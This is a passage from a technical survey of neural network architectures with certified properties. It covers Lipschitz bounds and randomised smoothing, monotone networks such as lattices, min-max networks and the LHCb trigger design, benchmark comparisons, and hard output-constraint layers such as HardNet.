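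Randomised smoothing is the main rival method. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes a vote. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks currently give the best certified results for Euclidean distance. The two are closely related. Brau and colleagues show that if one passes the vote shares through the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function $\Psi$, the resulting scores are Lipschitz with constant $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The certified radius is

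$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of the two leading classes. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and shares of 90% and 10%, it is 0.32.

Smoothing works with any classifier, but it can only estimate the vote shares, so each certificate takes thousands of runs of the network and holds only with high probability. Leino and colleagues found that smoothing certified 64.2% of CIFAR-10, compared with 58.4% for GloRo. Certifying the test set took about ten hours with smoothing and less than half a second with GloRo.

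### Transformers

Attention computes each token's output as a weighted average of all the tokens, where a token is one element of the input sequence, such as a piece of a word or a patch of an image. The weights depend on the tokens themselves. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the standard version has no finite Lipschitz constant. The simplest case has tokens that are single numbers $x_1, \dots, x_N$, with

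$$f_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad P_{ij} \propto \exp(a\,x_i x_j).$$

When $x_i = 0$, all the weights are equal and $f_i$ is the plain average of the tokens. Its derivative with respect to $x_i$ at that point is

$$a\,\text{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_N) + \tfrac{1}{N}.$$

Moving $x_i$ slightly away from zero shifts the weights towards the tokens at one extreme, and this changes the average more when the tokens are further apart. With $a = 1$, the derivative is 67 for tokens 0, 10 and $-10$, and 6,667 for tokens 0, 100 and $-100$. Because the derivative keeps growing as the tokens spread out, no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

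Attention has a Lipschitz constant if its inputs stay within a fixed range, but the constant grows with that range. Kim and colleagues instead proposed attention weights that depend on the squared distance between token vectors, so that very distant vectors have almost no influence. This version is Lipschitz on all inputs if the same matrix transforms both vectors before the comparison. Its Euclidean bound grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens.

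Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept dot-product attention but scaled the dot products down more than usual, which makes attention 1-Lipschitz as long as no token's root-mean-square size exceeds 1. They replaced each residual sum with a weighted average, removed layer normalisation and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. Their optimiser, Muon, produces updates with a known spectral norm, so they could calculate how much to shrink each matrix's large singular values to stay within the limit.

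Newhouse and colleagues trained a small transformer on Shakespeare's text with a Lipschitz bound below 2. It predicted 60% of the held-out characters correctly, and its loss was lower than a published baseline's, although they note that the baseline may not have been well tuned. The method worked much less well for a 145-million-parameter model trained on internet text. With a bound of 10, that model predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, against 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model, they had to loosen the limits on the weights until the bound reached $10^{264}$ and train on four times as much text.

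A bound of $10^{264}$ is useless for certification, since even a gap of a million between the top two scores would give a radius below $10^{-257}$. The bound is probably also far above the true constant. The largest activation in that model on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained one, so the network operates far from the worst case the bound allows. The limits on the weights did stabilise training, as the same architecture diverged when it had neither the limits nor layer normalisation.

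Other groups have concentrated on vision. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites designs including LipShiFT, a shift-based vision transformer from 2025, and another with 1-Lipschitz attention. Brau and colleagues consider Lipschitz-bounded transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification. LipNeXt takes its overall layout from LiResNet and borrows from transformer-era vision networks only the idea of combining image positions through very simple operations. It does not use attention. Randomised smoothing remains an option for a model that needs attention, because it requires no Lipschitz bound on the model itself.

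## Building a network that is monotone in chosen inputs

A Lipschitz bound limits the size of a function's slope, while monotonicity only fixes its sign. The sign is easier to control because a product of non-negative numbers is never negative, however many layers there are. The oldest construction, which Archer and Wang published in 1993, guarantees monotonicity solely by requiring non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions.

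*Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives a short proof of monotonicity for one input, and the same steps work for several. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two inputs with $x \le x'$ in every coordinate. If the values arriving at a layer satisfy $h \le h'$, then $Wh + b \le Wh' + b$, because multiplying by a matrix $W$ with no negative entries keeps the order. A non-decreasing activation also keeps the order, so the next layer receives ordered values. Since the inputs are ordered, repeating this step for each layer shows that the outputs are ordered too.

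To train such a network, the optimiser can adjust an unconstrained matrix $V$ while the network uses the square, absolute value or exponential of each entry as the weight. Every $V$ then gives a monotone network. If the output should fall when an input rises, reversing that input's sign is enough. An input with no monotonicity requirement can have first-layer weights of either sign, but all later weights must still be non-negative because the chosen inputs also pass through them.

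### Why ReLU makes the network convex

With ReLU, the most popular activation, a network with non-negative weights is convex at any depth, so it cannot represent monotone functions that are not convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The network is convex because ReLU is convex and non-decreasing, and both a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights and a non-decreasing convex function of a convex function are convex.

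Suppose the data are the points $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$, which rise and then level off. Convexity requires

$$f(1) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(0) + f(2)\big).$$

If no error exceeds $e$, then $f(1) \ge 1 - e$, $f(0) \le e$ and $f(2) \le 1 + e$. Substituting gives $1 - e \le \tfrac12 + e$, so $e$ is at least 0.25. The straight line $0.25 + 0.5x$ achieves an error of 0.25, so adding hidden units can't reduce the error further. The network cannot represent any effect that weakens as the input grows, such as a risk score that rises less with each further missed payment.

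Bounded activations such as the sigmoid aren't convex, so they avoid the problem. But Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, describe two drawbacks. Poor initialization can push the units onto the flat parts of their curves, where gradients almost vanish and training slows down. The network's output also has fixed upper and lower limits, so it can't continue a trend beyond the data.

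### Minima and maxima of rising lines

Joseph Sill's min-max network, from the late 1990s, uses linear functions with non-negative weights and combines them as

$$f(x) = \max_j \min_k \,(w_{jk} \cdot x + b_{jk}).$$

Both operations preserve monotonicity, and the minimum supplies the concave bends that ReLU can't. The function $\min(x, 1)$ fits the three points exactly.

With enough pieces, these networks can approximate any continuous monotone function $f$ on a box. One construction assigns each point $p$ of a fine grid a group containing the constant $f(p)$ and one steeply rising line per input. With suitable offsets, the group's minimum equals $f(p)$ wherever $x \ge p$ and drops quickly elsewhere. The maximum of these minima over all grid points is then close to $f(x)$. With ten grid points per input and five inputs, this construction needs 100,000 groups.

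Training is the main difficulty. At each input a single line determines the output, so only that line receives a gradient, and some lines may never come into use. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, credits Christian Igel's 2024 smooth version with fixing this. The smooth version did well in the polynomial tests by Krasnov and colleagues. With six inputs, its median squared error was 0.02, compared with 0.05 for their own monotone Kolmogorov–Arnold network and 0.10 for a lattice model.

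Besides prediction, monotone networks can serve as barrier certificates, which are functions that prove a system never reaches an unsafe state. Such a function is low on the starting states and high on the unsafe ones, and the system can't move from low values to high ones. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) train these certificates in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*. Each branch of their network takes the maximum of several increasing linear functions and passes it through a one-input monotone network. The output is the minimum over the branches.

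If the system and the certificate are both monotone, the certificate's extremes over a box of states lie at two opposite corners, so there is no need to search the interior. Alavi and colleagues certified an oscillator network with 13,659 states using 13,666 simulator queries and about 13 minutes of computing. A method based on Lipschitz bounds needed twice as many samples for each added state, and it ran out of memory. Checking only the two corners requires a monotone system in which an unsafe state remains unsafe when any coordinate increases.

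### Deep lattice networks

The monotonicity work that Yang and colleagues cited in 2020 is You, Ding and colleagues (2017), *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions*. A lattice is a look-up table that stores one trainable value for each corner of a unit cube and interpolates between them. With two inputs it computes

$$(1-x_1)(1-x_2)\,\theta_{00} + x_1(1-x_2)\,\theta_{10} + (1-x_1)x_2\,\theta_{01} + x_1x_2\,\theta_{11}.$$

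Its derivative with respect to $x_1$ is

$$(1-x_2)(\theta_{10}-\theta_{00}) + x_2(\theta_{11}-\theta_{01}),$$

a weighted average of the differences along the two edges that run in the $x_1$ direction. The lattice is therefore monotone in $x_1$ exactly when neither difference is negative. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) proved the general version, which requires $D\,2^{D-1}$ such comparisons if all $D$ inputs are monotone. That is 80 comparisons on 32 values for five inputs, but over ten million on about a million values for twenty.

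"Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions" avoids very large tables by combining many small lattices with two other kinds of layer. A calibrator applies a piecewise linear function to a single input and is monotone if its values never decrease from one keypoint to the next. With keypoints at 0, 1 and 2 and values 0, 1 and 1, it fits the three points above. A linear embedding takes weighted sums of the inputs before they reach the lattices, with non-negative weights on the monotone inputs. If a lattice has at least one monotone input, every later layer must be monotone in that lattice's output. The lattice's other inputs can still raise or lower the result, because the lattice need not be monotone in them.

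After each gradient step, a projection moves the parameters to the nearest values that satisfy the inequalities. It sets negative embedding weights to zero and averages neighbouring calibrator values that are out of order. For lattices, the projection needs an iterative solver, which You and colleagues ran to a tolerance of $10^{-7}$. Enforcing monotonicity this way takes much more computation per training step than taking absolute values of weights. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) also criticises lattices as rigid.

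Lattices with simplex interpolation can compute minima and maxima, as You and colleagues proved. Two lattice layers and an embedding can therefore imitate a min-max network and approximate any partially monotone function. This result doesn't quite cover the networks they trained, because all their experiments used the multilinear formula above instead. With that formula, stacked lattices that share no inputs reduce to one large lattice, so any gain from depth has to come from the layers in between.

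On Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, the deep lattice network reached 86.08% accuracy and a min-max network 84.63%. A two-layer lattice model called crystals reached 85.87% with a twelfth of the parameters. On another task, predicting human ratings from ten monotone inputs, the squared errors were 1.2096 for the deep lattice network, 1.2109 for crystals, 1.3447 for the min-max network and 1.3939 for a ReLU network with non-negative weights. Lattices clearly helped here, but depth added little. The ReLU network did worst, as one would expect if the true relation levels off.

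Deep lattice networks are still in use. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) uses them to forecast whole distribution functions, which can't fall as the threshold rises.

### Integrating a positive network

Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, constrain the derivative instead of the weights. They write

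$$F(x) = \beta + \int_0^x f(t)\,dt,$$

where $f$ is an ordinary network whose last activation makes its output positive. Its weights can have either sign and its architecture is free. The other inputs can enter both $f$ and $\beta$ without restriction, so $F$ is monotone in one input and unconstrained in the rest. In this form the method handles only one monotone input at a time, because integrating along one input says nothing about the slope in another. Wehenkel and Louppe sketch a proof that $F$ can approximate any monotone function with a continuous derivative.

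They compute the integral by evaluating $f$ at a fixed number of points between 0 and $x$ and taking a weighted sum of the results. Their tests used 100 points, so each output took 100 runs of the inner network, which can run in parallel. For training, they differentiate under the integral sign, which keeps memory use independent of the number of points.

The guarantee applies to the exact integral, but the computed one can violate it. Suppose $f$ has a narrow spike. As $x$ grows, the evaluation points spread out, and one of them can move onto the spike and then off it, so the computed $F$ rises and then falls. Wehenkel and Louppe limited the approximation error by bounding the Lipschitz constant of $f$, using the layer normalisation of Gouk and colleagues. They found that fewer than 100 points were enough as long as the constant stayed below about 1,000. For images of handwritten digits,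 25 points were enough with a bound of 1.5.

They designed the method for normalising flows, which model a probability distribution by transforming it into a simple one through an invertible function. A strictly monotone function is invertible, and its derivative $f$, which the likelihood requires, needs no extra computation. They left comparisons with other monotone networks on ordinary prediction tasks to later work.

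### Mixing convex and concave activations

A simpler remedy keeps the non-negative weights and changes some of the activations. Reflecting ReLU through the origin gives

$$-\text{ReLU}(-z) = \min(z, 0),$$

which still never decreases but is concave. One such unit fits the three points, since $1 + \min(x - 1, 0) = \min(x, 1)$.

Runje and Shankaranarayana's *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) divides each layer's units among a convex activation, its reflection and a bounded activation built from the same function. The user supplies a vector with 1 for each input the output should increase with and $-1$ for each input it should decrease with, and this vector determines the signs of the first layer's weights. The outputs of later layers increase with all their inputs. *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025) uses Runje and Shankaranarayana's layers to model the internal energy of a fluid,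 which increases with entropy and decreases with volume, so its vector is $(1, -1)$.

The method adds almost no computation, but the user has to decide in advance how many units get each activation. The proof of universal approximation used only the bounded units and required more layers as the number of inputs grew, though a few layers worked well in practice.

Sartor and colleagues explained why in 2025. They proved that four layers with non-negative weights are enough for any number of inputs, even without the bounded units, if the three hidden layers alternate between activations that level off on the left, like ReLU, and activations that level off on the right, like its reflection.

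Their proof builds a staircase through any $n$ points from a monotone function:

1. For two points with different target values, the one with the higher target must be larger in at least one coordinate. A first-layer unit can therefore separate them with a rising step.
2. Each unit in the second layer combines these steps to mark a region that contains one chosen point and none with a higher target.
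3. The third layer combines the complements of those regions. Each unit marks the points whose target is at least a given value.
4. The output layer adds the rises from one target value to the next, none of which is negative.

The second and third layers have to level off on opposite sides to form these regions. The steps need very large weights, so the result gives no control over the Lipschitz constant.

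The theorem also implies that a four-layer ReLU network with non-positive weights can approximate any monotone function, whereas non-negative weights produce only convex functions at any depth. When two consecutive layers have non-positive weights, their minus signs cancel, and the activation between them acts as its reflection, $-\text{ReLU}(-x)$. For example, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ has weights of $-1$ in both layers and equals $\min(x, 1)$.

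Such a network is awkward to train. If its biases start at zero and the inputs are positive, every unit in the first layer outputs zero and has no gradient. Sartor and colleagues therefore let the sign of each weight choose the activation. They divide a free matrix $W$ into its positive part $W^+$ and negative part $W^-$ and compute

$$W^+\sigma(x) + W^-\sigma(-x) + b.$$

The first term increases with $x$ because $\sigma$ does. In the second term, $\sigma(-x)$ decreases as $x$ increases, but the negative weights reverse this, so the term also increases. Every $W$ therefore gives a monotone layer, and training needs neither constraints nor special initialization. The layer requires a second matrix multiplication, which made no measurable difference to speed in the paper's tests. The paper leaves open whether activations that never level off, such as leaky ReLU, can also work.

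### Monotone curves on every connection

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks put a trainable curve on each connection, so a monotone version needs rising curves. Krasnov and colleagues build each curve from B-splines, which are smooth local bumps, and such a curve rises if the coefficients of successive bumps increase. They define the coefficients by

$$\gamma_1 = \omega_1, \qquad \gamma_k = \gamma_{k-1} + \exp(\omega_k),$$

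so every choice of the free parameters $\omega_k$ puts them in order. Exponentials also keep the scaling weights positive, and ReLU replaces the usual base activation, which falls in places.

An earlier design, MonoKAN, satisfies the constraint only for some parameter values and needs projections during training. The new version trains with ordinary gradient descent. Its main advantage over the other architectures is transparency, since a user can plot the curve on each connection. It has nearly the same number of parameters as an unconstrained Kolmogorov–Arnold network.

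### Adding a slope to a Lipschitz-bounded network

The LHCb physicists needed both monotonicity and a Lipschitz bound. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams obtained the first from the second in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*. They start with a network $g$ whose partial derivatives all lie between $-L$ and $L$, and add $L$ times each input in the chosen set $S$:

$$f(x) = g(x) + L\sum_{i \in S} x_i.$$

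The partial derivatives of $f$ lie between $0$ and $2L$ for the chosen inputs $S$, and between $-L$ and $L$ for the others. Therefore $f$ is monotone in the inputs in $S$, and its Lipschitz constant is at most $2L$ when distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the inputs.

For the three points, $L = 0.5$ is enough. The function

$$g(x) = 0.5 - 0.5\,|x - 1|$$

takes the values 0, 0.5 and 0, and adding $0.5x$ gives 0, 1 and 1. With $L = 0.4$ the slope of $f$ can't exceed 0.8, so $f$ can't rise by 1 between the first two points and must miss one of them by at least 0.1. The user has to choose $L$ in advance, and it must be at least half the steepest slope that the data require. Rescaling an input gives it a limit of its own.

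The 2021 paper states that the construction works only when distance is the sum of absolute changes, but it doesn't make the reason entirely clear. A Euclidean bound of $L$ also keeps every partial derivative of $g$ between $-L$ and $L$, so $f$ would still be monotone. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) shows that the problem with the Euclidean bound is that it makes $f$ less flexible. For $f$ to be flat in two chosen inputs at once, the gradient of $g$ in those inputs must be $(-L, -L)$, which has Euclidean length $1.41L$ and so exceeds the bound.

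The method obtains the right bound by limiting the sum of absolute weights in each column of each matrix. It shrinks only the columns that exceed the limit, so one large column doesn't reduce the weights in the others. This trained better than dividing the whole matrix by its norm.

The choice of activation matters more here than in most Lipschitz-bounded networks, because $g$ has to fall at the full rate $L$ wherever $f$ should be flat. If $g$ reached only 80% of its allowed slope, $f$ would rise at $0.2L$ or more everywhere. The $g$ in the example contains an absolute value, which a norm-limited ReLU network can't represent, so Kitouni and colleagues use the sorting activation of Anil and colleagues.

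Nolte and colleagues conclude that the construction with sorting can approximate every monotone function within the slope limit. But the theorem they rely on assumes that row sums are limited after the first layer, and it doesn't cover networks with limited column sums, which trained best.

### Selecting collisions at LHCb

The team built this architecture to find heavy-flavour particles, which contain a beauty or charm quark and travel about a centimetre before they decay. LHCb's trigger combines particle tracks in pairs and estimates the decay point each pair came from. The classifier uses four features: the total transverse momentum of the two tracks, how inconsistent the tracks are with coming from the original collision, how well they fit the decay point, and the distance between the decay point and the collision relative to the measurement error.

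Real heavy-flavour decays tend to have large momentum and displacement, but the most extreme values come more often from background, such as particles produced in collisions with the detector material, or falsely reconstructed tracks. An unconstrained network therefore learned to reject the most displaced decays. This maximised the share of simulated signal it kept overall, because few known heavy-flavour particles live longer than about 10 picoseconds, but it also made the trigger less sensitive to long-lived particles, including any not yet discovered.

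A training set cannot include undiscovered particles, so the physicists who select events at LHCb imposed the rule that outliers are more interesting. They did this by making the network's score monotone in features that measure how unusual an event is. The Lipschitz bound limits the effect of detector faults and simulation errors. According to *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (2023), these networks replaced the decision trees that physicists had used for this selection in earlier runs.

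In a separate toy test, *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* fitted noisy samples of a logarithm with part of the range missing. Unconstrained networks followed the noise and sometimes turned downwards beyond the data. The monotone networks kept rising or stayed level, even when the last few points sloped down.

### Results on tabular data

Sartor and colleagues compared nine methods on five common datasets, which cover reoffending by defendants (COMPAS), loan default, heart disease, comments on blog posts and the fuel economy of cars. Besides the methods above, they tested boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees), the scalable monotonic network (Kim and Lee, 2024) and the method from *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), which trains with a penalty and then verifies the result. The first three columns give accuracy in per cent, so higher is better. The last two give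 the root-mean-square error for blogs and the mean squared error for cars.

| Method | COMPAS | Loans | Heart | Blogs | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 68.5 | 63.7 | – | 0.176 | – |
| Penalty and verification | 68.8 | 65.2 | – | 0.159 | – |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3 | 65.2 | 89 | 0.154 | 10.31 |
| Min-max network | 67.8 | 64.9 | 75 | 0.163 | 10.14 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9 | 65.1 | 86 | 0.161 | 13.34 |
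| Mixed activations | 69.2 | 65.3 | 89 | 0.154 | 8.37 |
| Scalable monotonic network | 69.3 | 65.0 | 88 | 0.150 | 7.44 |
| Lipschitz plus linear term | 69.3 | 65.4 | 90 | 0.160 | 7.58 |
| Activation chosen by weight sign | 69.5 | 65.4 | 94 | 0.149 | 7.34 |

The newest method is best or joint best in every column, but most of its leads are small. On COMPAS and loans, the old network with non-negative weights and sigmoids is within 0.2 percentage points of it. A non-negative network with ReLU did worst in the rating task of You and colleagues, so the poor reputation of non-negative weights is probably due more to convexity than to the sign constraint. The car results differ more, but two of the three best scores have an uncertainty of 1.2, which is too large to rank them. The clearest gain is on heart disease, where the newest method scores 94% and the runner-up 90%.

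Krasnov and colleagues report similar figures for their monotone Kolmogorov–Arnold network on other splits of the same data. The network scored 69.6% on COMPAS, 65.5% on loans and 89.6% on heart disease, with errors of 0.154 on blogs and 6.7 on cars, though the cars figure has an uncertainty of 4.2. These benchmarks test monotonicity only lightly. Only 8 of the 280 blog features and 2 of the 13 heart disease features are monotone.

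The table contains no unconstrained network, so it doesn't show how much monotonicity reduces performance. Tan argues that this reduction doesn't matter in credit scoring because banks already use a fully monotone pipeline. They feed hand-made monotone features, such as counts of missed payments, to boosted trees with monotonicity constraints. A new network should therefore have to beat that pipeline. In Tan's simulations, a network that learned how to weight past payments gained at most 0.019 in AUC, the probability of ranking a random bad case above a random good one. The gain appeared where the analyst's fixed features did not capture the right rate of decay. Beyond the range of the training data, the trees' scores stopped changing, while a strictly increasing network continued to rank customers.

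*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) enforces monotonicity through training alone, rather than through the architecture. Its average error over ten runs was lower than that of a constrained monotone network. None of the ten runs violated monotonicity on a dense grid of inputs, but this does not guarantee monotonicity for every input.

### How large a monotone network must be

For networks of threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, early constructions needed more layers as the number of inputs grew. Mikulincer and Reichman proved in 2022 that four layers are enough, and Sartor and colleagues extended this to units that level off on one side. Their construction can use a first-layer unit for every pair of data points, so 100 points may take 4,950 units.

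A monotone network that matches a monotone target $f$ exactly on a fine enough grid also approximates $f$ between the grid points. At any $x$ between two fitted points $p \le q$, the network and the target both lie between $f(p)$ and $f(q)$, so they differ by at most $f(q) - f(p)$. A fine enough grid makes this difference small, but ten grid points for each of five inputs already make 100,000 points and about five billion pairs. Like the corresponding results for Lipschitz-bounded networks, this is only an upper limit.

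Mikulincer and Reichman showed that for some monotone functions, a network with non-negative weights needs more units than an unconstrained one, and the gap grows faster than any power of the number of inputs. Without negative weights, the network can't subtract, and subtraction can greatly shorten a computation even when the final result is monotone. Their result doesn't apply directly to integration or to the Lipschitz construction, because the inner networks in both can have weights of either sign.

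The limit is much milder for networks that produce features for another program rather than a final score. Krasnov and colleagues proved that a monotone network can separate a finite dataset into the same neighbourhoods as any smooth feature extractor, using at most twice as many output features. They split each non-monotone feature into a rising part and a falling part, then reverse the sign of the falling part. On the interval from $-1$ to $1$, for example, $x^2$ is the difference between $x^2 + 2x$ and $2x$, both of which rise. The bound applies to the number of features, not the number of units needed to compute them. The method also doesn't help with a single score, which must itself be monotone.

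### When the assumed direction is wrong

A hard constraint overrides the data, so a false one does damage that more data can't repair. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, describes a simulated drug trial in which doses $t$ range evenly from 0 to 10 and the average health outcome is

$$m(t) = 10\sin(\pi t/14).$$

The outcome rises from 7.8 at a dose of 4 to 10 at a dose of 7, then falls back to 7.8 at a dose of 10.

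With unlimited data, the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error follows the true curve up to a dose of about 5.5 and then stays flat at 9.4. At the highest dose it overstates the outcome by 1.6. It predicts the same outcome at doses of 7 and 10, so it gives no reason to prefer 7. A strictly increasing architecture would predict a better outcome at 10 than at 7, although a patient would do just as well on 4 as on 10.

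The mistake would be hard to detect from the usual accuracy figures. Individual outcomes vary around the average with variance 1, so even a perfect model has a mean squared error of 1, compared with about 1.16 for the monotone model. An unconstrained model is therefore worth fitting too, so that the two can be compared along each constrained input, especially near the ends of its range, where the errors in this example are largest.

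The LHCb trigger also imposes a rule that its training data contradict, since the most displaced candidates in those data are mostly background. The physicists accept a lower score on the simulation because they want to keep unusual events. In the drug trial, the model is supposed to describe the response to the dose, so overriding the data in this way is an error.

Correlated inputs can cause a subtler problem, because monotonicity describes how the output changes when one input rises and the others stay fixed, which may never happen in the data. Kitouni and colleagues give the extreme case where two chosen inputs satisfy $x_2 = -x_1$ throughout the training set. Whenever one of these inputs rises between two training points, the other falls, so the constraint does not limit the trend across the points, and the output can fall as $x_1$ rises. They call this case ill posed and warn users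 to watch for it.

If the output rises and then falls as an input increases, the single-peak networks of Zhao and colleagues are a better choice than a monotone network. For one input, they pass an increasing calibrator into a piecewise linear function whose values rise up to a central keypoint and fall after it. Training adjusts the calibrator to locate the peak. Inverting the calibrator at the central keypoint then gives the input at the predicted peak, such as the best dose. With several inputs, a single-peak lattice needs at least three keypoints per input, so five inputs require at least 243 values, compared with 32 for a lattice with two keypoints per input.

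## Enforcing an output constraint on a region of inputs

Limits on each layer's weights can make a whole network monotone or Lipschitz-bounded, but they can't enforce an output constraint in the same way. For example, Yang and colleagues use a toy rule that keeps outputs between 2.5 and 3 for $x$ from $-0.3$ to $0.3$. This rule relates the network's input to its final output and implies nothing about any single layer.

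Weights also have no location in the input space. A ReLU unit in the first layer is active on one whole side of a plane, so a change to its outgoing weight affects inputs both inside and outside the region. Several units can cancel each other outside it. For example,

$$\text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) + \text{ReLU}(x-2)$$

is zero except between 0 and 2. But the cancellation needs exact relations between the weights, and a training step that changes only one of them restores an effect on every larger input.

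More complicated conditions on the weights exist. *Learning Neural Networks under Input-Output Specifications* (2022) replaces the activations and the rules with quadratic constraints, and obtains a convex condition on transformed parameters. This condition certifies that the outputs for each of several input regions stay within a set specified for that region. Most other methods change the training loss or the network's final output instead of constraining the weights.

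The example below uses the rule above, with the values 2.5 and 3 themselves allowed. Suppose the data outside the region favour the function $g(x) = 1 + x/2$. This function is increasing and has Lipschitz constant 0.5, but it breaks the rule throughout the region, where its outputs range from 0.85 to 1.15.

### Penalising violations at sampled inputs

The simplest method draws inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the region and adds a penalty to the training loss. For an allowed interval from $a$ to $b$, a common choice is

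$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i}\Big[\text{ReLU}\big(a - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \text{ReLU}\big(f(x_i) - b\big)^2\Big].$$

The method works with any architecture, any region we can sample, and any rule whose violation has a usable gradient. The samples don't need labels.

To see what the penalty does, let training adjust only the offset $c$ in $f(x) = c + x/2$, and let the data contribute a loss of $(c-1)^2$. Offsets from 2.65 to 2.85 would satisfy the rule. With one sample at $x = 0$, the total loss is smallest at

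$$c = \frac{1 + 2.5\lambda}{1 + \lambda},$$

which is 1.75 for $\lambda = 1$, 2.36 for $\lambda = 10$ and 2.49 for $\lambda = 100$. The output at the sampled point never quite reaches 2.5, because the data always pull it back a little. Even in the limit of an infinite penalty, the output at the unsampled point $-0.3$ would be only 2.35.

A real network is flexible enough to fit both the data and the rule, and more samples leave smaller gaps between them. But a low penalty doesn't prove that the rule holds between samples, so a guarantee needs a separate check after training. *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) adds that the weight $\lambda$ is hard to tune and that a penalty can change the solution no matter how well $\lambda$ is tuned.

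### Moving the output to an allowed value

A final layer can instead correct whatever the network produces. If the allowed outputs at $x$ form an interval from $a(x)$ to $b(x)$, the nearest allowed value to $g(x)$ is

$$P(x) = \min\big(\max(g(x), a(x)),\, b(x)\big).$$

In the example this gives 2.5 everywhere in the region.

With several outputs, a rule can limit a weighted sum of them, with weights and limits that depend on the input. For a single inequality $a(x)^\top y \le b(x)$, the nearest allowed point is

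$$P(x) = g(x) - \frac{a(x)}{\|a(x)\|^2}\,\text{ReLU}\big(a(x)^\top g(x) - b(x)\big).$$

*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives an example with two outputs, where the first must be at least $x$ times the second. At $x = 1$, the formula moves $(3, 5)$ to $(4, 4)$.

Finding the nearest point generally has no closed formula once there are several inequalities. HardNet therefore uses a different correction. It writes the rules as $b^l(x) \le A(x)y \le b^u(x)$, with one row of $A$ for each two-sided inequality, and computes

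$$P = g + A^{+}\big[\text{ReLU}(b^l - Ag) - \text{ReLU}(Ag - b^u)\big], \qquad A^+ = A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}.$$

Multiplying by $A$ shows why this works. Since $AA^+ = I$, each violated row moves exactly to its limit, and each satisfied row keeps its value. The inverse exists only if the rows of $A$ are linearly independent, so there can be no more rows than outputs.

HardNet's corrected output satisfies the rules but may not be the nearest point that does. Suppose the rules are $y_1 \le 0$ and $y_1 + y_2 \le 0$, and the raw output is $(1, -2)$, which breaks only the first. The nearest allowed point is $(0, -2)$, but HardNet keeps the sum at $-1$ and returns $(0, -1)$. This also affects Lipschitz bounds. Near this output, HardNet's correction can enlarge a change in the raw output by a factor of $\sqrt2$, whereas moving to the nearest point of a fixed convex set never enlarges a change.

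Min and Azizan proved that a network with the layer can still approximate functions that obey the rules, because the corrected output is at most $1 + 2\|A^+\|\|A\|$ times as far from such a function as the raw output was.

Training through the layer can stall. In the example, the corrected output inside the region is 2.5 whether the network's offset is 1 or 2, so data from the region produce no gradient for the offset. Min and Azizan found that other data in the same batch usually keep the training going. They also suggest leaving the layer out for the first few epochs.

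### How well the corrections work

Min and Azizan tested HardNet on a function of one input between $-2$ and 2, with a different upper or lower limit on the output in each of four intervals. In one version, all 50 training points lay between $-1.2$ and $1.2$, and in the other they covered the whole range. DC3, a 2021 method by Priya Donti and colleagues, takes repeated gradient steps on the output to reduce violations of inequality constraints. The errors are mean squared errors over the whole range.

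| Method | Error, narrow data | Largest violation | Error, full data | Largest violation | Test time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1.85 | 3.16 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 6.0 |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.9 |

With the narrow data, the rules supplied information that the data lacked, and HardNet's error was less than a tenth of the unconstrained network's. With the full data, the rules did not make the fit more accurate. The comparison puts the penalty at a disadvantage because Min and Azizan applied it only at the training samples. Since a penalty needs no labels, they could also have applied it beyond 1.2, where there were no data.

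*Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response* (2026) warns that a correction layer can encourage overfitting, because the underlying network may learn complicated patterns that become acceptable only after the correction. One version of Min and Azizan's experiment, with both upper and lower limits, showed little sign of this. They trained on just ten points across the range, and HardNet's error was 0.15, compared with 0.14 for the unconstrained network.

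HardNet also did well on larger problems. Min and Azizan trained it to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. It violated none of the constraints and reached an average objective of $-14.10$ (lower is better), against $-14.28$ for a conventional solver. It took 6.7 milliseconds on the test set, compared with 1,182 for the solver. The network with a penalty was faster, at 0.4 milliseconds, but it slightly violated all 50 equalities.

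*Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (2026) uses the layer to keep predicted traffic flows within road capacities and to balance the flows into and out of each junction.

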